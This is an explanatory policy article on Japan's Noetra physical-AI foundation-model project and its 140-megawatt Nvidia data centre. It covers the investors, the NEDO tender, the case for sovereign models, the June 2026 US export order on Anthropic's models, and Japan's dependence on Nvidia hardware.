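# Japan's Noetra project and the 140-megawatt Nvidia AI data centre

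## What Nvidia and Japan have announced

The Noetra data centre is a planned 140-megawatt computing facility in Japan for training artificial intelligence that controls robots and industrial machines. Noetra, a Japanese company with 44 firms and organisations as investors, plans to install about 27,500 Rubin GPUs and 13,750 Vera CPUs, both made by the American chipmaker Nvidia. The two companies announced the plan in Tokyo on 16 July 2026. As of December 2026, construction is due to start in April 2027 and operation in June 2028.

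It belongs to a larger government programme, the FRONTia Project, which runs from fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2030 (the Japanese fiscal year starts in April) and has a budget of up to ¥1 trillion, about $6 billion. The programme is formally titled "Development of Multimodal Foundation Models with a View to AI Robotics and Physical ...". Noetra plans to use the data centre to train those models.

In its release of 16 July, NVIDIA (2026) called the initiative "the world's first national AI infrastructure for physical AI". The words "for physical AI" narrow the claim considerably, but Nvidia's own headline omits them, as do the headlines *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (Tom's Hardware) and *Japan, Nvidia launch world's first national AI infrastructure* (Davison, 2026). Cawley (2026) shortened the phrase further in *Nvidia is building the world's first 'national AI'*.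 Even the full version is a supplier's description of its own project, and The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* noted that no independent party had made the claim.

A joint release by Noetra and its four core members gives the construction and opening dates; Nvidia's release has no timetable. Neither release names a site. *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, places the chips in Sakai, in Osaka Prefecture. *What Is "Noetra," the 44-Company Alliance Led by SoftBank?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's blog post, also places them there and adds that the building is a former liquid-crystal panel factory that the telecommunications company SoftBank bought and converted. This is plausible because SoftBank has promised Noetra "AI infrastructure", but it remains a press report.

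### The terms and the equipment

Physical AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, chiefly through robots and machines. At NEDO's February 2026 briefing, *公募説明会* (2026), Japanese officials listed factories that control themselves, autonomous robots and self-driving cars as intended uses. A robot arm that picks up an unfamiliar part has to determine from camera images where the part is and how to grip it, and training on text alone helps little with either. This is why the officials insisted on multimodal models, which can handle several kinds of data, such as text, images, video and sound.

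A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, from which others build specialised ones. A machine-tool maker could take a general model and train it further on records from its own plant, which costs far less than training one from scratch. To do this, it would need the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can adapt the model and run it on their own computers, while a customer who only rents access over the internet depends on the owner to keep the service going. Nvidia promises in its release that domestic developers will get broad access to the weights of Noetra's models.

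Training consists of a huge amount of fairly simple arithmetic, repeated until the weights settle. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of it. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but the chips suit AI because they do thousands of calculations at once. The CPU, a general-purpose processor, runs the programs and supplies the GPUs with data. Rubin is Nvidia's 2026 generation of GPU, and Vera is the CPU that goes with it.

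No single chip could train a large model in a reasonable time, so the chips have to work together. A rack is the cabinet that holds them. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack joins 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs into one system, and by the count of Tom's Hardware the Japanese order comes to 382 such racks. Three more Nvidia products complete the list:

- Spectrum-X is the Ethernet networking that connects the racks to one another.
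- BlueField processors take over networking, storage and security chores, which leaves the CPUs free for other work.
- DSX is a reference design, a ready-made plan for the whole data centre that builders can follow in place of drawing up their own.

Nvidia's name for a data centre built to train and run AI models is an "AI factory".

Operators usually state the size of an AI data centre in electrical power, here 140 megawatts, because electricity and cooling limit how many chips it can hold more than floor space does. Divided among 27,500 GPUs, 140 megawatts is roughly five kilowatts for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment.

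### Who does what

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) launched the programme and is responsible for its policy. It also convenes a governing board whose conclusions shape the technical goals as the field develops. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a state research agency, runs the programme day to day. Under the programme's founding document, NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, the agency appoints a project manager and holds a yearly "stage gate" review, at which outside experts test the models and decide whether the work should continue.

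According to the plan, NEDO is commissioning this research because a competitive foundation model needs so many GPUs that private Japanese companies would struggle to pay for them alone. The market for such a model may also be unreliable, because outside events such as another country's export controls could shift demand.

The commission has two tracks. In the Development Track, Noetra builds the models and supplies them to users. In the Exploratory Track, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) leads research into theory, component technologies and model architecture, with institutions in Japan and abroad. NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, a one-page summary of the winning proposal, describes the two as a single effort, with AIST's research running ahead of Noetra's development. According to 台灣產經新聞網, 13 research institutions will take part,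 including Oxford and Cambridge. NEDO wanted the Exploratory Track because it doubted that Japanese companies could keep up with such a fast-moving field by working only with one another.

Nvidia is a supplier and technical partner. The two parties NEDO selected are Noetra and AIST. Noetra is to establish the data centre and develop the models with Nvidia's equipment, so a headline such as "Nvidia is building the world's first 'national AI'" misstates the relationship. Nvidia also offers its own open models and software for use alongside Noetra's.

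Noetra plans to start work before the data centre opens, using computers that Japan-based providers already operate, and to release its first model, for language and reasoning, in fiscal 2026. If the data centre opens on time in June 2028, a little under three years of the five-year programme will remain.

### Noetra and its investors

The company first came to wide notice on 12 April 2026, when the news agency Jiji Press, citing unnamed sources, reported that SoftBank, Sony, Honda and the electronics and computing company NEC had led its creation. Each had taken a stake of more than 10 per cent, according to Jiji's *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI*, and other firms were negotiating for smaller stakes. A day later, SiliconANGLE's *Japanese tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI for robots* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei Asia, reported that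 SoftBank and NEC would develop the AI, Honda would be the first to use it, in self-driving vehicles, and Sony was interested in robotics.

The company was then called Nihon AI Kiban Model Kaihatsu, or "Japan AI Foundation Model Development". The older name still appears in brackets beside the new one in NEDO's list of selected parties, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」実施予定先一覧*. Accounts of the founding date differ, but all place it in the first half of 2026. The chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, left SoftBank to run the company.

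Each of Noetra's four founders reportedly owns "more than 10 per cent" of the company, which guarantees only a little over 40 per cent in total. The Next Web describes Noetra as majority-owned by the four, which may be true, but the reported stakes don't confirm it.

By July the number of investors had grown to 44, and the joint release names 42 of them. They include the industrial robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa Electric and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, and the machine tool makers DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak. Nippon Steel, JFE Steel, the builders Kajima and Daiwa House, the drug company Daiichi Sankyo and the power generator JERA are also investors, as are Japan's three largest banks and several insurers. Two of the country's best-known AI developers, Preferred Networks and Sakana AI, have invested too. Hamamoto cites reports that about 28 of the 44 are manufacturers.

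Many of these companies compete with one another, but they all have field data, such as records from factories, building sites, hospitals and other workplaces, that nobody can collect from the internet. Access to these records is the main reason to want such a wide group of shareholders. However, a company can buy a stake without handing over data, and the joint release does not specify what each investor will contribute.

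Noetra's research organisation centres on engineers seconded from its core members, other investors, AIST and other participants. Preferred Networks, which has worked on foundation models and robot control, is investing in Noetra and taking part in the development work (Preferred Networks, 2026).

### From the tender to December 2026

NEDO opened its call for proposals on 24 March 2026 and closed it at noon on 22 April, so the April reports about the new company appeared while the tender was still open. Under NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), applicants had to propose the whole programme, including both tracks. Reviewers would ask whether an applicant's people had built foundation models from scratch and run computing systems with large numbers of GPUs. A new company could hardly have such a record of its own, which helps explain why the engineers of SoftBank and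 Preferred Networks matter so much to the project.

The timetable set a panel of outside experts for late May, an internal NEDO committee for mid-June and a decision by the end of June. METI announced the result on 30 June, along with ¥387.3 billion for the project, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. The government tied the announcement to a broader goal of having 10 million AI-equipped robots at work in Japan by 2040, as CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reported.

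The public launch followed on 16 July at a Tokyo hotel. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi sent a video message, and the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke. GENIAC, METI's existing support scheme for AI developers, records the speeches in its *Event Report* (2026).

None of these announcements was a signed contract. NEDO lists Noetra and AIST as the planned implementers, and under the rules it can change the research or reduce the budget before commissioning the work. It expected to sign the first contract in late August 2026. That contract was to run only to the end of March 2028, about two months before the data centre is due to open. The rest of the programme depended on the stage gates and on government budgets.

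As of early December 2026, there is no known public confirmation that NEDO and Noetra signed their contract on schedule, and no known report of a delay. This is weak evidence either way, because NEDO's rules allow it to publish contract details but don't require it to. There has also been less news about Noetra itself since August. The next milestones that outsiders can check are the release of the first model, due by the end of March 2027, and the start of construction, planned for April 2027.

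### Three views of the project

Supporters argue that Japan needs its own AI model to make use of its valuable industrial data and make up for its shrinking workforce. Tamba puts this case most starkly in *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan* (Stan, 2026). Critics, including The Next Web, respond that a country that buys its entire computing system from one American company has exchanged one foreign dependence for another. The market research firm IDC takes neither side in *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) and holds that the real test is what Noetra and its investors manage to do with the machine.

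## The case that Japan needs its own foundation model

The basic plan that NEDO adopted in March 2026 is the fullest official statement of the supporters' argument, which starts with data. NEDO expects physical AI to make factories more productive and to take in Japanese industrial data as it does so. A machine-tool maker's records of tool wear, cutting speeds and rejected parts contain much of the knowledge that its rivals lack. If only foreign companies have capable models, the firm has to give them those records or go without the technology. NEDO therefore wants a domestic multimodal model that Japanese companies can rely on for years while keeping their field data safe.

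NEDO also argues that Japan needs power-saving AI more urgently than other countries do, because it produces little energy of its own. Japanese developers of specialised models currently build on foreign models, whose power use depends partly on design choices their makers made with other customers in mind. NEDO fears that those makers' business strategies, and their home countries' industries and energy supplies, could determine how efficient Japanese AI is. Efficiency also matters for the budget because the programme's money comes from green transition bonds, as Stan reports.

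The plan mentions foreign trade controls only as a risk to the market for such models, although it is usually retold as a warning that another government could use them to cut Japan off. The worry about access appears in the June outline of the winning proposal, where NEDO lists doubts about continued supply alongside Japan's growing "digital deficit", the gap between what the country pays foreigners for digital services and what it earns from them.

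The last step in the argument is the cost of GPUs. If private firms can't afford to build the model and foreign models may not stay available on acceptable terms, the state has to pay. NEDO treats the model as infrastructure for all of industry. This is probably the strongest part of the argument, because thousands of firms could build on one general model, but no single firm would gain enough from it to justify the expense.

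Tamba, Noetra's chief executive, adds a reason to move quickly. Japan mostly watched while American and Chinese laboratories led in language models, and its own chatbots never attracted many users, by Stan's account. Tamba is betting that the contest over robots is still open and that Japan's long experience with hardware will help. The phrase "last chance" refers to this bet.

### What Japan hopes to earn

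The economic aim comes from the government's AI Robotics Strategy of 26 March 2026. The Cabinet Secretariat's summary, *AIロボティクス戦略*, set a target of more than 30 per cent of the world market by 2040, worth ¥20 trillion, which would make Japan a third power in robotics beside the United States and China. The revised summary of 27 May put the whole market at ¥60 trillion and spread the planned 10 million robots over 18 fields, including shipbuilding, nursing care and police work.

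Nvidia called the same target "an estimated $133 billion opportunity" without giving a source. The figure is probably based on METI's *AIロボティクス戦略検討会議 第１回事務局資料* (2026), a January briefing paper that converts at ¥150 to the dollar. At that rate, ¥20 trillion is $133 billion. At roughly ¥161, the rate behind Stan's July figures, it is closer to $124 billion.

The ¥60 trillion is a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey for multi-purpose robots, chiefly humanoids, but also four-legged machines and wheeled ones with arms. McKinsey expects that market to take off only around 2030. METI officials wrote in January that they could not yet see much domestic demand for such robots, which makes them a risky investment for manufacturers. The $133 billion is the share of the market Japan hopes to win, calculated from McKinsey's forecast. It covers sales of whole robots, and the models inside them account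 for only part of that.

Japan also starts from a weaker position in robotics than its reputation suggests. METI puts its share of the ¥0.8 trillion world market for industrial robots at 65.9 per cent in 2022, below the figure of about 70 per cent that press reports often give, and adds that the share has been slipping. The market for service robots, including drones, was more than three times as large, and Japan had 11.7 per cent of it, against 35.5 per cent for American companies and 33.3 per cent for Chinese ones. Japan's share of the two markets combined was about 24 per cent. The categories don't match the 2040 forecast exactly, but to reach 30 per cent Japan clearly needs to gain share in the kinds of robot where it has been weak.

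METI has acknowledged two reasons for Japan's weakness in multi-purpose robots. Officials had not foreseen how quickly AI would make these robots practical, and the robot strategies of 2015 and 2019 had failed to create enough orders to keep production lines going. Funding is also a problem. The largest funding rounds of Japanese robot start-ups run to tens of billions of yen, while the American humanoid maker Figure AI raised more than ¥150 billion in September 2025. A domestic foundation model could help with the first of these problems, but it would do little to increase orders or funding.

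### The launch, and Nvidia's interest in it

The speeches of 16 July followed NEDO's reasoning fairly closely. Prime Minister Takaichi said that reliance on foreign AI had "posed challenges for AI development here at home", according to GENIAC's record, and called data from factories, logistics and infrastructure a source of Japanese competitiveness. She expects ¥80 trillion of public and private investment in physical AI, including semiconductors, by fiscal 2040. Akazawa, the industry minister, argued that Japan, as an ageing and disaster-prone country, collects data that others lack. His example was the dismantling of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where engineers have to adapt sensors and cameras to high radiation.

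Nvidia's Huang went further than either, telling the audience that "Japan should not outsource its national intellectual capital" and that Japan itself must build and protect its AI. His company would sell the project its 27,500 GPUs, so he has a commercial interest in this advice.

Nvidia stands to gain from the alternative too. On the same day, Fujitsu announced a physical AI initiative built on Nvidia's technology, and the heads of the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries appeared beside Huang, according to an Associated Press story carried by WOKV, *Fujitsu and leading Japanese robotics companies to use Nvidia technology* (2026). Evertiq's *Nvidia partners with Japan firms to advance physical AI* (2026) lists Japanese firms that intend to join the Nvidia Cosmos Coalition, which will help build open models for physical AI. The list includes SoftBank, Sony and NEC,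 so three of Noetra's four founders plan to work on a foreign-led alternative to Noetra's product. It also includes Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki, all investors in Noetra.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Japanese industry has no alternative. It doesn't show that the companies doubt Noetra, since joining a coalition requires little and a sensible company would want access to both models.

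### Adapting a foreign model instead

The main alternative to NEDO's plan is to skip training from scratch, the most expensive stage. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and a Japanese company can adapt such an "open-weight" model to its own records just as it would adapt Noetra's.

Developers have many models to choose from in late 2026. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish general-purpose models, and METI officials still list the "DeepSeek shock", the sudden fall in the cost of AI, among the main developments since 2025. For physical AI, developers can use the three open model families that Nvidia plans to offer alongside Noetra's models: Nemotron for language and reasoning, Cosmos for representing and predicting physical scenes, and GR00T for controlling humanoid robots.

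Japan already spends public money on adapting open models. METI's July slide deck, *経済産業省のAI政策のご紹介* (2026), lists a Sakana AI project among those GENIAC supports. Sakana is adapting an open model, which METI doesn't name, into an AI agent suited to Japanese institutions and customs, and the stated attraction is low cost. Sakana is also an investor in Noetra.

GENIAC has also supported the opposite approach. By January its results included a Japanese model with 100 billion weights, trained from scratch, that beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at Japanese. This narrows NEDO's premise about GPUs but doesn't refute it, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and was far from the frontier by then. A Japanese developer can train a respectable model with some help, but it can't afford to train one that competes with the best in the world. Even then, the premise only establishes who would have to pay for such a model,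 not whether Japan needs one.

The premise about data is weaker. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers sends nothing back to the maker, so local control of the weights protects its records whether the model is foreign or Noetra's. Kawasaki, Yaskawa and Fanuc are jointly recording about 5,000 hours of touch, vision and movement data from manual factory work, again with METI's support. Engineers could use these recordings to adapt a foreign model as well as to train a Japanese one.

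A weaker version of the data premise is sound. Noetra might include field data in its model's initial training, before any company adapts it, and Japanese manufacturers would be very unlikely to send their records to developers in California or Shenzhen for that purpose. How much the data would improve a robot is a technical question, and any improvement depends on manufacturers being willing to share their data with Noetra.

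NEDO's argument about energy is partly right. Whoever holds a model's weights can cut the electricity needed to run it, for instance by storing the weights less precisely or by training a smaller model to imitate it. NEDO expects much of the saving in its own programme to come this way, and by March 2029 it wants a base model that can generate artificial training data for smaller, more efficient ones. An open foreign model could also generate this data if its licence allowed it. Its maker would still have chosen the underlying design, and a Japanese developer with different priorities might design a more efficient model. But NEDO doesn't estimate how much electricity that would save, and training the model will occupy a 140-megawatt data centre.

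### The June 2026 withdrawal

Three months after NEDO wrote its plan, a US government order tested the premise about supply. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to bar every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, from using its newly released models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

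Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards, and it disputed that the technique was dangerous enough to justify a recall. On 26 June the government let a few vetted users back into Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models began to return on 1 July. The law firm HSF Kramer, in *License to model* (2026), describes the episode as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. By coincidence, METI announced Noetra's selection on the day the controls ended.

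*Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reported that allied countries were calling for "sovereign technology" within days of seeing Washington cut off access at will. The Japanese lab Sakana AI advertised its new Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", as quoted in Inshorts' *Japanese AI lab takes dig at Mythos ban*. This is marketing, but it suggests that the lab expected customers to care about that risk.

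They have some reason to. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority for the order plausible while the facts behind it were still unclear. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. A government that can act this quickly against a product with hundreds of millions of users could do so again, and a factory whose robots ran on AI rented from such a supplier would have no time to prepare.

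All this is good evidence against renting, but much weaker evidence for training a Japanese model from scratch. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. The dispute concerned cybersecurity, and a model for gripping machine parts might not cause the same alarm. Above all, both affected models ran on computers Anthropic controlled. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights. A Japanese company running a downloaded model on its own servers could have kept using it throughout June.

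### What a downloaded model can't guarantee

A company that downloads an open model secures only that version. The maker may keep its next model private or change the licence, and a government may stop the release. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government worried about an open model has its best chance to act before publication.

Washington has already stepped in at that stage. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that pressure from the administration had led it to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few government-vetted organisations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the recipients as a small set of US companies. The same pressure would work on the developer of an open-weight model, though GPT-5.6 is not one.

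The rules for the next such case are secret. The administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Japan could turn to Chinese models instead, and RANE expects American restrictions to help Chinese developers sell abroad. But Beijing could withhold a successor just as easily, and few Japanese officials would consider dependence on China more secure.

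The harm from having no successor model depends on how quickly the old one becomes outdated. A model that sorts parcels well in 2027 will probably still sort them well in 2030. A manufacturer competing with Chinese or American rivals whose robots improve every year would feel the loss much sooner, and the government's 2040 target would put Japan in that position.

The supply argument still holds if it means that Japan should be able to go on producing better models if others stop sharing theirs, though NEDO never quite spelled that out. This justifies keeping engineers who know how to train a large model, and enough computing power for them to do it. It doesn't by itself justify a budget of ¥1 trillion, because a smaller team that continued from the last good open-weight release would provide some of the same protection. Noetra's models would also have to keep up, because Japanese firms would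 have little reason to switch to one that was worse than a foreign model they had downloaded two years earlier. Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, conceded at the launch, according to GENIAC, that Japan still struggles to compete with the most advanced models.

The same premise is awkward for the project itself, because Noetra plans to buy chips and advanced computing hardware from Nvidia. Until the June order, which applied to models, American export controls in this field had mostly concerned such hardware, as HSF Kramer note.

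## The objection that the project depends on one foreign supplier

Critics point out that Japan justifies the project by the need for independence, yet the project will get its processors, networking, building plan and much of its software from one American company, Nvidia. The Next Web wrote that Japan had handed "the entire stack to a single American vendor", meaning every layer of equipment and software that an AI developer needs. It described the result as owning the models while "renting the silicon". Noetra plans to buy the chips rather than rent them, but the complaint doesn't depend on that difference.

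Taiwanese reporter 張 (2026), in *繞著地球看AI-從AI消費國到AI生產國*, calls this dependence a structural contradiction in the "homegrown" label, and cites a report in Japan's Asahi Shimbun that Nvidia's Huang spoke first at Noetra's launch. *「44社出資」の利害調整／後悔の予感しかない国策AI「ノエトラ」* (2026), in the Japanese magazine FACTA, mocks the industry minister's delight at Huang's visit and notes that Huang had skipped Japan on a trip to Taiwan and South Korea about six weeks earlier.

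theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty Just Grew a Body* is mostly enthusiastic about Noetra but concedes the point, calling the arrangement "sovereignty with an asterisk" because of the Nvidia chips. It also quotes Tamba warning that a change in foreign law could shut down a production line that foreign AI controls, and the critics apply the same reasoning to the chips.

This objection predates Noetra. Dale (2025), in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, called Huang "somewhat self-serving" for criticising Britain's lack of AI infrastructure, since Britain would fill the gap largely with Nvidia chips. Jang, in *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency*, argues more generally that governments and companies talk of autonomy while staying within US-dominated infrastructure.

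Whether the objection holds depends partly on how "sovereign AI" is defined. Tanabe (2025), in *世界が再注目、実現に動き出すソブリンAI*, a Daiwa Institute of Research paper, defines it as the ability to develop and run AI independently with as little outside dependence as possible. SoftBank, one of Noetra's founders, uses a looser definition in *Keywords Explained* (2025), which requires only that a country or company can develop and operate AI within its own borders, in line with its laws and values. Noetra's plan easily meets SoftBank's definition, but it meets Tanabe's only if Japan could not have built the machine with less outside dependence.

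Few countries have found an alternative to Nvidia. 林 (2026), in *ソブリンAIにおけるNVIDIAの92％シェア分析と各国の独自LLM基盤整備に向けた選択肢*, reports on a study by the research firm Counterpoint of more than 170 language models from 55 countries, excluding the United States and China. Nvidia supplied 92.4 per cent of the chips used to train them, and its American rival AMD supplied 4.1 per cent. Japan's choice is easier to defend because it is the normal one, but that doesn't reduce the risk of depending on a single foreign supplier.

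### The layers one by one

**GPUs** are the hardest layer to replace. AMD sells GPUs that can train large models, and LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, runs on them. But AMD is subject to the same American export law as Nvidia, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both companies' advanced chips. A second bidder would have helped Noetra on price but left it just as exposed to American export controls or a crisis around Taiwan. Switching before Noetra signs for the chips would mainly mean a delay and some technical risk. Switching afterwards would mean buying a second computer. Tom's Hardware puts the price at $5 million to $7 million a rack, which comes to between $1.9 billion and $2.7 billion for the 382 racks.

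Nvidia's Vera CPU has plenty of substitutes, from Intel, AMD and soon Fujitsu. But Nvidia's rack comes as one system, so a buyer can't keep the GPUs and swap the CPUs, and has to order a different kind of server at the outset. Vera uses the instruction set of Arm, a British company that SoftBank's parent controls, but the royalty Arm earns on each chip gives Japan no say over who receives the chips.

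Noetra needs one network inside each rack and another between racks. Inside a rack, the GPUs communicate over Nvidia's own NVLink, which is built in. Between racks, the plan is to use Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet. Ethernet is an open standard that Broadcom, Cisco and others also support, so Noetra could invite competing bids for this part while keeping Nvidia's GPUs. Changing suppliers after the centre opens would require new switches and a period of retuning, while very expensive processors sat idle. Other companies also make alternatives to Nvidia's BlueField processors, but engineers would have to adapt the storage and security software to use them.

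Other engineers could draw up a facility design to replace DSX. Noetra has the builder Kajima among its investors, and *SoftBank leads Japan's sovereign AI push, with Foxconn eyeing the compute backbone* (Tu, 2026) describes the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn as a likely infrastructure partner. But once builders have fitted the cooling pipes, power feeds and floors to Nvidia's racks, installing another maker's racks may require substantial rebuilding. To avoid this, Noetra would have to ask for a more flexible layout before construction starts in April 2027.

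Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, an open framework that runs on several makers' chips. On Nvidia hardware, PyTorch relies on CUDA, the company's own software for running general calculations on GPUs. Nvidia also offers NeMo, a set of libraries for training and adapting models. 林 argues that managers of publicly funded projects choose CUDA because it is mature and they can't risk a visible failure, and that developers who tune a model to CUDA early on then have a reason to stay with it. Moving to AMD would mean rewriting the most heavily tuned parts of the code, then finding out why training runs had become slower or unstable. For a five-year programme, the delay would probably matter more than the engineers' pay.

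The finished weights depend much less on the supplier, because engineers can usually convert a model trained on Nvidia chips to run on another company's.

Nvidia's open models (Nemotron, Cosmos and GR00T) look like the easiest layer of its technology to replace, because Noetra's models are meant to be substitutes for them. StorageReview's *NVIDIA and Japan Launch 27,500-GPU Vera Rubin AI Factory* describes them as open, portable models that Japanese organisations can run anywhere. The Institute of Science Tokyo, for example, has used Nemotron material to build its Japanese-language Swallow models.

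Switching away from Nvidia gets harder once a model is built into a robot. According to StorageReview, Nvidia intends to run Cosmos 3 Edge, a small model that lets a robot perceive and act without a connection to a data centre, on its own small Jetson computers. Kawasaki Heavy Industries, a Noetra investor, plans to develop surgical and hospital robots with Nvidia's models, simulation tools and on-board computers. A manufacturer that later wanted to switch would have to adapt a new model, perhaps redesign the robot's electronics, and repeat its safety tests. For a hospital robot, this work could take longer than the original development.

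None of this is part of Noetra's order for 27,500 GPUs, but it could prove the most lasting dependence. IDC thinks the argument about a single vendor misses the point, but it concedes that using the technology could make Japan more dependent. Replacing the computers inside the 10 million robots that the government wants by 2040 would be a far larger job than switching one data centre to a new supplier when its chips wear out.

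### What Nvidia or Washington could withhold

An interruption would do different damage depending on when it came.

Noetra is most exposed before the racks from its first purchase arrive. A delay or refusal in 2027 would leave it with a building and no computer. It is also exposed to price increases. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper relaying Nikkei Asia, put the project's expected cost at ¥1.8 trillion in November, up from ¥1 trillion (*日本投资“AI国家队”成本激增*, 2026). It attributed the rise to more expensive memory and a weak yen. The increase is weak evidence against relying on Nvidia in particular, because AMD's GPUs also need advanced memory and AMD would also expect payment in dollars.

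The data centre will need support and spare parts from the day it opens, because with this many processors some will fail every week. Engineers will need replacements, software fixes and occasionally help from Nvidia's specialists. If all of that stopped, the data centre would keep running, but with fewer working parts each month. Noetra could reduce the effect by storing spares in Japan and keeping copies of the software it uses.

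Being unable to buy Nvidia's future chips would hurt Noetra more as time passes. Rubin dates from 2026, and a developer that can't buy its successors will need more electricity and time to train the same model than rivals who can. No agreement Noetra signs now is likely to remove that risk, because it concerns products Nvidia hasn't yet sold.

American export law could apply to all three, since it covers parts, software and technical help as well as new chips. But the Commerce Department aimed its controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022, mainly at China, and as of 2025 an ordinary sale to a Japanese-owned company needed no licence under them. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion" rule, which would have capped how many advanced chips most countries could import but exempted Japan and 17 other partners. The Trump administration announced in May 2025,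 just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

That record is reassuring, but it doesn't establish which terms apply in December 2026 or will apply when the racks ship. Noetra would have to check the regulations in force before each delivery. Being an ally doesn't guarantee an exemption either. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models covered every foreign national, including Japanese nationals. Chips have one advantage over a rented model in such a case, because racks already in Japan would keep working if the US changed its rules.

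Japan also has some leverage. Ibiden, a company in Gifu Prefecture, is one of Nvidia's main suppliers of substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of the machine. Voltgrid News' *Ibiden Plans $12.5B for Four AI Chip Substrate Buildings in Gifu* (2026) reports that the company plans four new buildings after 2030. According to FACTA, Huang also dined with the heads of Japanese semiconductor companies during the July visit. Nvidia therefore has good commercial reasons to keep Japan content. Those reasons would matter less to a government acting on security grounds, and Tokyo could hardly block substrate exports without hurting Ibiden first.

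### Japanese alternatives

Japan has chip projects of its own. Preferred Networks, a company at the centre of Noetra, designs AI processors under the name MN-Core. In *生成AIの進化と未来*, a talk at the finance ministry, the company's president, Okanohara (2026), lists two generations, MN-Core and MN-Core 2, along with a computing cluster and a cloud service that run on them. A third chip, MN-Core L1000, is due in 2027, although Preferred Networks expected to deliver it in 2026 when it announced the chip in November 2024.

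Preferred Networks also designed the L1000 for inference, which means running an already trained model, rather than for training. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange results continually for weeks, and the company would have had to prove a new processor, its networking and its software at that scale before 2028. It joined a project built around Nvidia's chips, so it evidently doesn't think its own are ready to replace them here.

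Fujitsu's MONAKA is a CPU, so it could at most replace Vera, Nvidia's CPU. Fujitsu plans to release it in 2027 with 144 cores and stresses its low power use. TSMC is to make its most advanced parts, so Japan would still depend on Taiwan. In slides for a METI committee, Fujitsu (2025) describes a joint platform that integrates MONAKA processors with Nvidia GPUs, and doesn't present MONAKA as a way to avoid relying on Nvidia.

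The state's next flagship supercomputer, FugakuNEXT, will also use Nvidia's GPUs. It is due at the research institute RIKEN in Kobe around 2030. Tom's Hardware reported that it will bring Nvidia into the national programme for the first time and has a development budget above ¥110 billion. According to Notebookcheck, it will use MONAKA-X, a successor to MONAKA, and connect it to the GPUs through NVLink Fusion, a version of Nvidia's connection that is open to other firms' chips. The previous machine, Fugaku, relied on Fujitsu CPUs and had no GPUs. In supercomputing, Japan has been moving towards Nvidia even where it has a capable domestic chip designer.

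Rapidus, a state-backed chipmaker in Hokkaido, would address the manufacturing part of the problem. It intends to make chips that other companies design, using a 2-nanometre process, among the most advanced in the industry. TokenRing (2026) gives 2027 for volume production, which matches the company's long-standing target, and reports that critics worry TSMC will have moved to a finer process by then. Even if Rapidus meets that target, somebody has to design a training GPU for its production line, test it and write the software, which usually takes several years. Rapidus also developed its process with the American company IBM, so even a chip designed and made in Japan would contain some American technology.

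None of these could have been the main training processor of a data centre that opens in June 2028. The project could have ordered a small MN-Core cluster alongside the Nvidia racks, which would have given Japanese engineers practice at moving models between the two. The stronger criticism is that if the government pays for Nvidia's chips in each new project because Japan's aren't ready, Japanese designers will have trouble in the 2030s finding the large customer that would help them get their chips ready.

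### Whether owning the models is enough

The usual reply is that chips can be replaced, while the lasting value is in the data and models. According to IDC, Japan is giving Nvidia control of computing while trying to keep ownership of its field data and the models built from it, which leaves the country somewhere between independence and subordination.

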